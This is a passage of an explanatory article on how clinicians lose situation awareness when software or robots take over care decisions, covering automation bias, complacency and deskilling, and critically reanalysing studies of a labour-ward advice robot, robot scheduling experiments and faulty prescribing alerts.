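# How clinicians lose track of a patient's condition when machines take over care decisions

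## What it means to lose track of a patient

Hospitals increasingly use machines that suggest or make care decisions. Some recommend which patient a doctor should see first or how often a nurse should take a blood pressure, while others set the flow of a drug themselves. A clinician who hands such a decision to a machine may stop gathering the facts that used to go into it, and so may know less about the patient. Psychologists studied this problem in process plants and cockpits decades before it reached hospital wards, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

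A hypothetical nurse is working a night shift on a surgical ward with twelve patients, where eight would be a full load. Software ranks the patients by risk, schedules their checks and recommends changes to fluids and pain relief. She accepts nearly all of its decisions without reading the reasons, because she doesn't have time. When the doctor on call phones to ask which of her patients is getting worse, she can only read out the software's ranking. She doesn't know enough about the patients' conditions to tell whether it is wrong.

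In practice the nurse delegated a long series of decisions that night, though the hospital's records will show that she made them. Delegation means letting a machine make or carry out a care decision that a clinician would otherwise make, and tapping the screen without looking amounts to that. Software like hers is decision support, which recommends or warns and leaves the action to the clinician. A closed-loop system measures the patient and adjusts the treatment without a clinician's approval each time. A robot is a machine that acts physically in care, by carrying, lifting or dispensing, so a program on a screen isn't one.

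### Noticing, understanding, foreseeing

The nurse has lost what specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call situation awareness. Here it means noticing the facts about a patient, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what comes next. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, divided it into these levels. Many rival definitions exist, several of them tied closely to flying, but Endsley's, from 1988, is general enough to apply elsewhere, according to a National Academies Press volume about soldiers.

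Suppose the patient in bed 6 is a 71-year-old man who had bowel surgery four days ago. His breathing rate has risen from 16 breaths a minute at eleven to 24 at three. His blood pressure and oxygen reading have barely changed, so the software still ranks him fifth.

- Level 1, perception: the nurse notices the 24, and notices that it was 16.
- Level 2, comprehension: she connects the fast breathing with his swollen belly and the date of his operation, and suspects that the join in his bowel is leaking.
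- Level 3, projection: she expects his blood pressure to fall before morning if she is right, and rings the surgeon now.

A nurse can pass one level and fail the next. If she sees the 24 but wrongly attributes it to pain, she passes level 1 and fails level 2, and her predictions will also be wrong.

*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) identifies attention and working memory as the critical limits on situation awareness. Twelve patients with five vital signs each produce sixty changing numbers, more than anyone can keep in mind, so being unable to recite the chart shouldn't count as losing track. Experienced staff work within these limits by using mental models, such as an idea of how a man should look on the fourth day after bowel surgery, and they notice when a patient departs from what they expect. The doctor on the phone set roughly the right standard,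 which is whether staff can say who is getting worse and what makes them think so.

### Stopping the simulation to ask

Nurses can't reliably report how aware they are of a patient's condition, because a person who has missed a fact usually doesn't know it. Endsley's firm, SA Technologies, lists a 2020 meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies' results) titled *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*. The title suggests that a questionnaire about how aware nurses feel may not show how aware they are.

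In Endsley's own technique, researchers stop a realistic simulation at a moment that the participant can't predict, blank the screens, and ask how things stood just before the stop. Then the simulation resumes. A procedure for air traffic controllers, *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, starts every stop by asking the controller to mark the position of each aircraft on a map of the sector. The researchers compare the marks with the simulator's record of that instant, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Level 3 can't be scored this way because there is no record yet of what will happen next, so an experienced observer has to judge what a controller with perfect knowledge would have expected.

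On a simulated ward, the monitors would go dark and clinicians might be asked what the breathing rate in bed 6 was and which way it was going, what they thought was wrong with that patient, and which of the twelve patients would need a doctor within two hours. In two studies reported in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, also from 1995, Endsley tested whether such stops change the behaviour being studied and concluded that the questioning did not intrude on normal performance.

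Work on a real ward can't stop for questions, but researchers can ask them while it continues. According to a web guide to *situation awareness* methods, these real-time probes are less disruptive but cover less, because there is time for fewer of them. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) examined the testing of new systems in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research body. They found no single standard method or metric for situation awareness, although buyers commonly require that a system maintain or improve it.

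A hospital study might count accepted recommendations, wrong doses and response times instead of measuring clinicians' awareness of a patient's condition, because computers record those events but not awareness. But the log entry for an accepted recommendation is the same whether a nurse knows the patient well and agrees with it or accepts it without looking at the patient.

### The person outside the loop

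A person who only supervises a machine is slow to notice when it fails and slow to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, where the loop is the cycle of measuring, deciding and acting that the machine now completes without her. The British psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described most of the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants with some examples from the flight deck. The designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including watching the machine and stepping in when it fails.

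She describes what a person needs in order to step in, starting with practised skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. Someone who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. The person also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Alarms also tend to go off when something unusual has happened, so the person who takes over needs more skill and less other work than average, and probably has neither.

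Watching a display isn't enough to keep track of a patient. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. The classic remedy is to make operators keep a log, but she dismisses it because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The nurse may have typed the 24 into bed 6's chart herself without taking it in.

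Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure, in Bainbridge's word, by correcting for its effects until it no longer can. For example, a device might raise a patient's oxygen supply whenever his blood oxygen dips. That reading would stay at 95% as his lungs got worse, and would drop only when the device could not raise the supply any further.

The best-known disasters of this kind come from aviation. Slides on cockpit automation from SA Technologies include the Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992, where the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the aircraft was following an instruction that the crew did not realise they had given.

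In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system (software built on specialists' rules), then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris name a shift from active to passive processing as the most likely cause. People seem to retain less from reading a conclusion than from reaching it themselves. This gave designers a reason to look at arrangements between fully human and fully automated control. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared a range of them in a simulated control task, in the hope of keeping the operator involved.

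This may not fully carry over to nursing. A control-room operator knows the process mainly through instruments, whereas a nurse still washes a patient, turns him and hears him groan, even when software decides on his fluids. But a nurse with twelve patients sees each of them for only a few minutes at a time, so she was already out of the loop on much of their care before any software arrived. A study showing that staff who use a machine don't know how their patients are doing therefore needs to compare them with equally busy staff without the machine, who may know no better.

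Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) question the remedies too. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, they use "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem worse, a sense they credit to Bainbridge. They apply the idea to her own field, human factors, and its standard tools: training, procedures, design and more automation.

### Complacency, bias and lost skill at one bedside

People who write about this subject often run complacency, automation bias and deskilling together. At bed 6 they would look quite different.

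Automation complacency is checking a machine less often than its real error rate warrants. For example, a nurse may assume a patient is all right because the software has raised no alarm, so she doesn't walk over to check on him. If he is getting worse, she has made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not point it out.

Automation bias is following a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Suppose the software recommends more morphine because the man is restless, and the nurse gives it without asking why he is restless. The drug slows his breathing, so the one sign that might have revealed the leak now looks better. This is a commission error, a wrong action taken because the machine recommended it.

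Deskilling is a clinician's loss of a skill through lack of use. The software is down tonight, so the nurse examines the man carefully and feels his belly, but she doesn't recognise what she would have recognised five years ago. A reminder to check can help against complacency and bias, but it wouldn't help her, because she did check. Her younger colleague may have a problem called never-skilling, in which a trainee never acquires a skill because a machine always did the task. Bainbridge already feared this for process plants, where the operators of her day relied on skills from years of manual control and their successors would not have that experience.

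The published definitions of complacency and automation bias are less clear-cut than the bedside version. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) distinguishes them by how the machine fails, so that wrong advice triggers automation bias and missing advice exposes complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) counts omissions, commissions and delays among the results of complacency. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes automation bias among clinicians as accepting the guidance and ceasing to look for confirmation, and reports that the effect seems strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. Wrongly accepting that advice would usually lead to an omission. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*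 (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on both and proposes a single model based on attention. Because the definitions differ, what a study's participants did or failed to do matters more than the label the study puts on its finding.

### The claim as a chain

The claim that busy clinicians lose track of their patients when machines take over combines several claims about cause and effect. Too much work leads staff to delegate to machines. They then check less, which makes them lose awareness of the patient's condition. As a result, they respond late when something goes wrong, and over months they lose the skill to respond. Each step needs its own evidence, but evidence for one step is often presented as evidence for another.

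| Step | What would support it | What leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Overload leads to delegation | With the same machine, staff hand over more decisions when each has more patients | High acceptance on a ward that happens to be busy |
| Delegation leads to less checking | Staff open fewer charts, visit fewer beds or look at the data less than the machine's error rate warrants | Frequent agreement with the machine |
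| Less checking leads to lost awareness | Staff answer worse when a simulation stops, compared with equally busy staff without the machine | Error counts, or how aware staff feel |
| Lost awareness leads to late rescue | Treatment starts later after the first warning sign, and the clinician did not know of the sign | Deaths or transfers to intensive care alone |
| Delegation leads to lost skill | The same clinicians do worse without the machine after months of using it | Results with the machine switched on |

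A heavy workload does not necessarily lead clinicians to hand decisions to a machine. Often the hospital buys the system and the nurse has little say. Management has then done the delegating, and workload may have had nothing to do with her part in it. People also resist automation. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She also cites an experiment in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operator went on making the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

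There is laboratory evidence that people check a machine's work less when their workload is higher. In eye-tracking studies that Merritt and colleagues review, people who missed the machine's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed its work. Moving that part to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem. Apparently people can look at a display while thinking about another task, so gaze is a decent measure of checking but a doubtful measure of awareness.

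The third step could even be reversed. A machine that takes over routine decisions might free the nurse to sit with her patients and get to know them better. López Forés, Lechardoy and colleagues (2024) describe this hope in *Automation of cognitive and physical tasks in the health and social care sector*, a review for the European Union's workplace-safety agency, but add that it is unclear what staff will do with the time. They also note that overseeing automated systems is work, and may increase the mental load that the systems were supposed to reduce.

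Loss of skill is only loosely connected to the rest of the chain. It requires delegation and time, but it could happen even to a clinician with a light workload. The standard example is a group of Polish endoscopists whose unaided colonoscopies found less after AI was introduced. Losing a skill can also lead back to the start of the chain, because a nurse who no longer trusts her own judgment has one more reason to accept the machine's recommendation.

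### What less checking costs

A hypothetical calculation gives a sense of scale for the checking step. Suppose the software makes 200 recommendations in a shift and 2% of them are wrong, which makes 4. Suppose also that the nurse can't tell beforehand which ones are suspect, so that her checks fall evenly on good and bad advice. Then

unchecked errors = recommendations × share wrong × (1 − share checked).

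If she checks 90%, 200 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.4 errors go unchecked per shift, or two every five shifts. If she checks 50%, 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2 errors go unchecked per shift. Her checking fell by a bit less than half, but unchecked errors rose fivefold because they are proportional to the share she skips, which rose from 10% to 50%.

The fivefold increase is in errors that nobody checked. The same increase would apply to errors that reach patients only if every check caught the mistake. If checks catch four errors in five, about 1.1 errors per shift get through at the higher rate of checking and 2.4 at the lower one. This is still bad, but the increase is roughly twofold. More frequent checking helps less when people are worse at spotting errors.

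Checks also take time. At a minute each, checking 90% takes the nurse three hours of her shift, and checking 50% takes an hour and forty minutes. The lower rate saves her 80 minutes but leaves 1.6 more errors unchecked. Whether that is complacent depends on what the errors would do and how she used the 80 minutes. If the errors concern the timing of paracetamol and she spent the time at bed 6, she probably chose well. Merritt and colleagues argue that inferring complacency only once an error has slipped through is somewhat circular, and some researchers would rather compare a person's rate of checking with an optimal rate. For most hospital software nobody has worked out the optimal rate, so people tend to apply the word in hindsight.

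A machine's errors become harder to find as the machine improves. If 2% of its recommendations are wrong, a nurse has to check 50 on average to find one error. If 0.2% are wrong, she has to check 500, which takes more than eight hours. Even at 2%, a nurse who checks 30 recommendations has about a 55% chance of finding no errors (0.98^30, if errors are independent), so her own experience could reasonably lead her to conclude that the machine works.

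The numbers don't measure whether a nurse is aware of a patient's condition. A nurse could check all 200 recommendations against the hospital's protocol by comparing one screen with another, and still be unable to tell a doctor on the phone how the patient is doing.

### Why the machine is seldom a robot

In 2026 hospital robots mostly carry things. The trade outlet PYMNTS reported in October that NEURA Robotics had launched a healthcare unit with a robot that moves empty beds, and that a hospital in Florida had started using Relay Robotics machines to carry specimens, medications and equipment. NEURA, which sells the bed robot, projects that each one can return more than 1,300 staff hours a year to patient care, or about three and a half hours a day. In a news release from the robot company Arrive AI, a medical assistant at a cancer centre in Indiana said she used to make 10 to 15 trips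 a day carrying specimens to the hospital laboratory, and spent at least 90 minutes walking.

Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *On Healthcare Robots*, sort the field into surgical robots, assistive robots that help patients physically or socially, and service robots that dispense medicines, disinfect rooms or let a distant clinician be present by video. Even in the robotic surgery that López Forés and colleagues describe, the surgeon stays in direct control, sitting at a console while the robot translates their hand movements into movements of the instruments.

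Automating these tasks hands over few care decisions, and handling an empty bed doesn't involve a patient. But some physical tasks show the nurse how a patient is doing. A nurse who feeds a patient, for example, can notice that he has begun to cough on his tea. López Forés and colleagues list feeding among the routine tasks for which developers have built systems to replace nurses. If such a system fed the patient, the nurse could miss the cough, even though nobody had delegated a decision to the system.

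Decisions go to software rather than robots because the scans, laboratory results and vital signs they rest on are already in a computer, and making a recommendation doesn't require a body, which would add expense and new ways to hurt someone. In *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, a review accepted for a 2027 journal volume, Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027) sorted 93 systems for remote and home care by how much they do. Of these, 67 (72%) analyse, warn or recommend and leave the action to people. Another 22 prepare, trigger or carry out an action, but only 8 of these act without a person's immediate confirmation. Just 16 of the 93 systems involve a robot. Robots were much more likely than the other systems to prepare, trigger or carry out an action (9 of 16, against 13 of 77), but none of the robots had reached sustained everyday use. The four systems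 that had reached it only analyse, warn or recommend.

Ragusa and colleagues caution against applying these numbers to healthcare robotics as a whole, and the numbers are weak evidence about hospital wards in particular. One of the 16 comes close to the nurse's situation. In a pilot study, a socially assistive robot, which works through talk and gesture rather than force, gave clinicians decision support on their hospital rounds.

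## A robot that advises nurses on a labour ward

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and clinicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have tested whether nurses and doctors follow a robot's advice on running a labour ward, and whether they still follow it when it is bad. *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on a simulated ward and a short demonstration on a real one. The robot only spoke and gestured. Its advice came from software that could have run equally well on a computer with a loudspeaker, and the experiment compared the robot with such a computer.

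### The resource nurse's job

The robot gave advice on the job of the resource nurse, who decides which nurse and which room each patient gets. She also assigns technicians to operations, calls in extra staff, and can delay or cancel planned inductions and caesareans when the ward is too busy. She works from a handwritten whiteboard. A labour nurse can usually look after two patients, but only one if that patient is pushing or in the operating theatre. The resource nurse can't choose when a woman starts to push, and when it happens she may have to find someone else for the first nurse's other patient.

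According to MIT News' *Robot helps nurses schedule tasks on labor floor*, the head nurse at Beth Israel coordinates 10 nurses, 20 patients and 20 rooms at once. Gombolay and colleagues put the number of possible plans for a 12-hour period above 2^1,000,000 in the worst case, so no computer can check them all to find the best one. It also isn't clear what "best" means, because experts can usually list the factors they consider but find it harder to explain how they weigh them.

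The researchers wanted to reduce overload. Gombolay told MIT News that a labour ward seemed a good place to automate scheduling and "take this significant burden off of workers". A resource nurse copes partly because the staff nurses know their own patients and start some tasks without waiting for orders. Robots that fetch supplies need orders, and each one adds to the resource nurse's work, so the team wanted robots that could take some initiative. Citing the research on lost awareness, they chose decision support over robots that decide alone.

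### How the software learned, and how it gave bad advice

The team had the software imitate resource nurses. Seven of these nurses worked with a simulated ward for a total of two and a half hours, which represented 60 hours of ward time. They made 3,013 recorded decisions, or about one every three seconds. The pace may be this high because the method also counts choosing to do nothing as a decision.

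The software learned from the options the nurses rejected as well as the ones they chose. Suppose a new patient arrives and the resource nurse assigns her to Ana, who has no patients, instead of Beth, who has one. The software describes each option by a few features: the type of patient, the type of bed and whether it is free, and how many patients the staff member already has. It subtracts Beth's features from Ana's and labels the result 1, for the better choice, then subtracts Ana's from Beth's and labels that result 0. A decision among five options yields four examples with each label.

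From these examples the program builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that predicts which of two options a nurse would choose first. Write f(a, b) = 1 if the tree prefers option a to option b, and 0 if it doesn't. To give advice, the program compares every option with every other and recommends the one with the most wins:

score(a) = sum of f(a, b) over all other options b.

To produce bad advice, the team had the program recommend the option with the fewest wins, which was usually impossible, such as moving a patient into an occupied room. They also produced bad advice that someone could carry out, such as sending a patient to triage after her operation, by removing the impossible options before taking the one with the fewest wins. Each bad recommendation came from one of these two methods, chosen at random.

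The features contain little information about a patient's condition. They distinguish a planned caesarean from a planned induction or an unplanned problem, but they don't include the patient's blood pressure or how her labour is going. So the participants were delegating the allocation of staff and rooms, and only the person at the controls could know if a patient needed more attention than her type suggested.

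### The robot against the computer

Twenty-four doctors and registered nurses took part, 23 of them women. The paper does not report how many had worked as resource nurses. After an eight-minute tutorial, each participant ran the simulated ward four times for ten minutes. Each run simulated about four hours, if the simulation's clock ran as fast as it had for the seven nurses.

In two of the runs the advice came from a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and in the other two it came from the computer. Both used the same synthetic male voice, and the advice also appeared as text on the screen. The accept and reject buttons stayed locked until the voice had finished. Each participant had one run of good advice and one of bad from each adviser, with eight or nine recommendations per run. The two good runs were consecutive, as were the two bad ones, and the order varied between participants. Nobody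 told them whether the advice was good or bad.

| Participants accepted | From the robot | From the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 176 of 203 (86.7%) |
| Bad advice | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |

The participants rejected 371 of 418 bad recommendations (89%), so they were clearly not tapping "accept" without thinking. They accepted slightly more good and bad advice when it came from the robot, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.24 and 0.34, respectively).

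That doesn't prove that the robot and the computer had the same effect. A standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accepted bad advice, from about 3 percentage points fewer with the robot to 9 points more. Even this is too narrow, because it treats 418 answers as independent when they came from 24 people. The team also ran a test for equivalence, but they switch their names for the two kinds of error partway through the paper, so it is unclear whether acceptance of bad advice passed the test.

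### When good advice turned bad

Some participants received good advice for two runs and then bad advice without warning. In their first bad run, they accepted 17.6% of the computer's bad recommendations. Gombolay and colleagues compare this with 6.7% in the run before the change and report a significant increase (p = 0.036). They found no significant increase for the robot, and conclude that its physical presence helped people adjust when the quality of the advice changed.

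The counts for each run make this hard to believe.

| Run of bad advice | Accepted from the robot | Accepted from the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (bad advice came first) | 9 of 51 (17.6%) | 5 of 48 (10.4%) |
| Run 2 (bad advice came first) | 5 of 52 (9.6%) | 4 of 60 (6.7%) |
| Run 3 (after two good runs) | 7 of 49 (14.3%) | 9 of 51 (17.6%) |
| Run 4 (after two good runs) | 5 of 52 (9.6%) | 3 of 55 (5.5%) |

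The 6.7% and the 17.6% come from different people. The 6.7% comes from participants who had started with bad advice and were in their second run of it, so no group went from 6.7% to 17.6%. The p-value of 0.036 is also one-sided, meaning that it tests only for a change in the expected direction. The paper reports two-sided values for its main comparisons, and the two-sided value here is 0.073, which is above the paper's threshold of 0.05.

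Right after the change, participants accepted nine bad recommendations from the computer and seven from the robot, a difference of only two. When the robot gave bad advice at the very start, before any good advice could have misled them, participants accepted 9 of 51 recommendations, as many as in the computer's worst run.

Participants accepted less bad advice in the second bad run than in the first, with both advisers and in both orders, and this simpler pattern fits the table better. Overall, acceptance fell from 30 of 199 (15%) to 17 of 219 (8%). People may just need a few minutes to find out that an adviser is unreliable, which is encouraging but has little to do with whether the adviser has a body.

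### Why the result looked reassuring

The researchers had reason to fear that bad advice would be more dangerous coming from a physical robot. In earlier studies they review, people were more willing to comply with odd requests from a robot in the room than from one on video, and more willing to take its advice on puzzles similar to Sudoku.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would follow a robot in a simulated emergency. Participants first saw how the robot behaved in an ordinary task, then had to choose whether to follow it amid artificial smoke and fire alarms. According to Gombolay and colleagues, all of them followed it, even when it took them along unsafe routes or seemed to be malfunctioning. Alan Wagner, who worked on that study, still writes in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*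 (2024), a summary of a talk, that people tend to overtrust robots and rely on them when they should not.

By comparison, a group that rejected 87% of a robot's bad advice looks very safe. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that expertise explains the difference, since the earlier studies tested novices and theirs tested professionals on a realistic version of their own work. They conclude that a robot may be able to take part in nurses' decisions without making them depend on it inappropriately.

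Expertise may well help, but the two experiments also differed in urgency. Computerworld (2016) reported that when Robinette's team took away the emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The labour-ward participants faced no smoke or alarms, and no real patient could be harmed. A resource nurse with two emergency caesareans at once might behave more like Robinette's participants did in the emergency. The labour-ward experiment did not compare busy runs with quiet ones, so it can't settle this or show whether overload makes staff delegate more.

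### How far the reassurance goes

The errors were probably easy to spot. A participant can reject a move into an occupied room by glancing at the screen. The paper doesn't separate impossible advice from advice that was merely poor. If the two kinds came up equally often and nobody accepted the impossible kind, the results would be much less reassuring, because participants would have accepted about one in four of the robot's poor but possible recommendations and about one in five of the computer's.

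The errors also came in blocks. Every recommendation in a bad run was bad, so a participant who caught one or two had good reason to suspect the rest. Hospital software is more likely to be right most of the time and occasionally wrong. Each participant heard about 35 recommendations, and at the 2% error rate of the night nurse's software, about half of the participants would never have heard a wrong one. The experiment did not test how well the same people would catch a rare error, which matters more for complacency.

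Ten minutes is also too short for habits to form, and the team say they want to follow nurses over days and weeks. Trust may grow in that time. *Enhancing Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare* (2025), which had people interact with a Nao robot acting as a caregiver, found that longer interactions generally led to higher trust. But it measured trust with questionnaires, so it doesn't show that people check a familiar robot less.

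The questionnaires on the labour ward support the same conclusion. Participants trusted the advisers much more when the advice was good (5.17 on a seven-point scale, against 3.22 when it was bad), and trusted the robot and the computer about equally (4.22 and 4.16). But on three items, about deception, suspicion and security, their opinion of the robot changed less between good and bad advice than their opinion of the computer did. Gombolay and colleagues count this tolerance of errors as a good sign for adoption, but it seems more like a warning, because a nurse whose opinion of an adviser hardly drops when its advice gets worse has less reason to start checking it. Aldebaran Robotics, which makes the Nao, paid for part of the research. That doesn't invalidate the counts, but it is relevant to the favourable interpretation.

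The largest gap is that nobody asked the participants about their patients. The experiment recorded clicks, response times and opinions. On average, participants responded about two seconds after the voice stopped, and slightly later when the advice was bad (2.35 seconds against 2.05, p = 0.077). They could read the text while the voice was speaking, so they had more than two seconds to think. Still, a participant could have got most of these decisions right by checking which rooms were free and which nurses had spare capacity, without knowing which woman was bleeding or who was likely to need the operating theatre next. Pausing the simulation to ask would have been easy, since it ran on a computer. It would have tested whether people who take good advice lose track of the ward, which could happen even if they reject all the bad advice.

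### Three hours on a real ward

After the experiment, the team took a Nao robot to a working labour ward. Its camera photographed the whiteboard, and software divided the picture into cells and tried to read the handwriting. In an earlier test, the software had identified handwritten names correctly about 84% of the time, so on the ward it gave its reading to a person to confirm. Staff pressed a button on a laptop and asked a question, such as where to move the patient in a certain room, and the robot answered aloud.

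Three people used the robot over three hours and asked it ten questions. Seven of the exchanges worked, and background noise spoiled the other three. The users were positive about it. A doctor thought it could spread the work more evenly among the nurses, and a resource nurse thought new colleagues could practise with it until the job became second nature. A labour nurse also saw it as a teaching tool. Teaching with the robot would work against never-skilling if trainees then did the job themselves.

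The demonstration showed that the parts could work together in a noisy place. It was far too small to show anything about safety or about what staff knew of their patients. It also depended on people updating the whiteboard by hand, which forces someone to collect the facts about each patient. If a hospital automated the whiteboard as well, staff would no longer have to collect those facts for it.

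### What people know when a robot makes the schedule

Some of the same researchers had already measured awareness outside healthcare. In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) had 20 people from a university, with an average age of 19.5, build Lego models in a laboratory meant to resemble a factory. The robot again helped decide who should do what.

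Each participant worked in a team with a PR2, a wheeled robot about the size of a person, and a human assistant played by one of the experimenters. The team had to fetch and assemble eight kits of parts. In one group, participants decided who would do each task. In a second, they chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In a third, the robot assigned every task. In all three groups, the robot worked out the order of the tasks, and everyone had three minutes to study the finished schedule.

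About 200 seconds into the work, the experimenter stopped it and asked what each member of the team was doing, what they had already done and what they would do next. The participants did not know that this was coming. Their score was the number of mistakes:

mistakes = tasks wrongly named + tasks left out, added up over the three team members.

For example, a participant who said that the idle robot was fetching kit E and forgot that the assistant was building kit A would have made two mistakes.

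| Who assigned the tasks | Mistakes about current tasks | Mistakes about past tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 1.00 | 3.38 |
| Participant and robot | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| The robot | 2.13 | 7.88 |

People whose robot made all the assignments knew least about what their team was doing. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because each group had only about seven people. The only significant difference for current tasks was between the robot's schedules and the shared ones, and the only one for past tasks was between the robot's schedules and the participants' own. The paper reports no significant difference in accuracy about future tasks, the closest measure of foreseeing what comes next.

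Participants who shared the decisions made the fewest mistakes about the present, but almost as many about the past as people who had decided nothing. They were less confident about the present than people who had made the whole schedule, although they were at least as accurate. If the team had relied on how aware people felt, it would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order or, at best, found a difference that didn't exist.

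One possible reason for the overall result is that participants who made the schedule spent longer on it. They had worked through all the tasks before the three minutes of study began, while the others were seeing the robot's schedule for the first time. This makes it harder to tell whether people remember a plan better because they made the decisions or just because they spent more time on it. The distinction may not matter much for a hospital, because saving time is the main reason to let a machine do the scheduling.

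The team advises designers to leave the main authority with a person when that person is likely to have to step in, or when a poor response would have serious consequences. Both conditions hold on a labour ward. But the Lego builders forgot who was doing which task. A resource nurse needs similar knowledge about her staff, so the finding is little evidence of whether she would know that a patient was getting worse. The experiment also ended with the questions, so nobody had to take over from a failed robot, and the effects of the mistakes were not tested.

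### People liked handing over the schedule

*Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier experiment with a similar Lego task. The 24 participants, recruited around a university campus, each tried all three arrangements. They were more willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks (p < 0.001), although the researchers had expected them to prefer sharing the decisions.

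The robot assigned the tasks in 30 seconds, while participants took 315 on average, and the team then finished building in 520 seconds instead of 582. In total, the work took 550 seconds when the robot assigned the tasks and 897 when participants did, a saving of almost six minutes. Nearly five of those minutes came from planning, which is when a person would have been learning the schedule. Participants who liked the arrangement were glad to be rid of that work. "Comparing times and planning for three agents was a headache for me," one wrote. Another disagreed: "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers."

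Together with the 2017 result, this suggests how a person who willingly hands over the schedule could lose track of the work. Handing it over is pleasant and quick, and the loss of awareness doesn't show until someone asks about the work. This could happen without overload, although overload would presumably make delegating more attractive.

However, these participants were in a very different position from nurses on a ward. In the first report of the experiment, published in 2014 under the same title, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues point out that their students and young professionals had no jobs to lose to a robot, and that each worked with it for a single 90-minute session. A resource nurse takes professional pride in her judgment and answers for the result. She may also know things about her patients and colleagues that she would not want a schedule to ignore. Some participants asked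 for a robot that assigns tasks but lets people override it, which would allow for such knowledge.

### Robots that contradict a person's memory

A newer study, *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), examined what people do when a family's healthcare robot contradicts someone's memory. Participants were more likely to follow the robot's recommendation than the human memory, and many would follow it even when they suspected a malfunction or interference by a third party. Whether the robot communicated with high or low transparency made no difference to this overtrust, which is evidence against the idea that a robot can prevent it by explaining itself.

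Hospital robots may also benefit from the hospital's reputation. In *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence* (2026), participants associated a robot in a hospital with advanced technology and better care, and one thought that robots might "check things more than once". They also wanted robots to stay within clear professional limits. These are opinions about robots in general, so they can't show how anyone would respond to a particular piece of advice. But a person who believes that a robot has already double-checked something has less reason to check it again.

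The memory study seems to contradict the labour-ward experiment, where people rejected most of the bad advice. The results may differ because participants on the simulated ward could check the advice against the rooms and nurses' assignments on the screen, and could see, for example, that a room was occupied. In the family scenario, people had only memory to check the robot against. A nurse who has stopped following her patients would be closer to the second situation. She might feel that the advice was wrong, but she would have to go and look at the patient before she could say why.

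## Doctors given wrong advice by a computer

Unlike staff on the simulated labour ward, a doctor who prescribes a drug or reads a scan usually can't spot bad advice at a glance. She has to look up the drug to check a warning about it, or read the mammogram herself to check the software's assessment. Researchers have studied such cases by planting errors in the advice, so they know which answers are wrong. In two of the three main sets of experiments, participants followed far more bad advice than the labour-ward staff did. One set also varied the workload, which makes it a fairly direct test of whether busy people check less.

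### Prescribing with faulty alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees. Their average age was 24, and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing. Each student used a simulated system to prescribe for nine invented patients. For each patient, they received a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated prescribing the dangerous medicine as a potentially lethal error in one case, a serious error in five and a significant error in three.

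For three of the patients, the software warned about the dangerous medicine and nothing else. For another three, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. For the rest, the students knew the alerts were off. They could open a standard drug reference at any time. The researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed.

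| Students' errors | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | 159 of 324 (49.1%) | 28 of 338 (8.3%) | 277 of 356 (77.8%) |
| Withheld a safe medicine (commission error) | 24 of 324 (7.4%) | 18 of 338 (5.3%) | 229 of 356 (64.3%) |

Correct alerts prevented most of the omission errors. When the alerts were wrong, the students missed the dangerous medicine in 29 more scenarios out of every 100 than when they worked alone, and withheld the safe one almost nine times as often.

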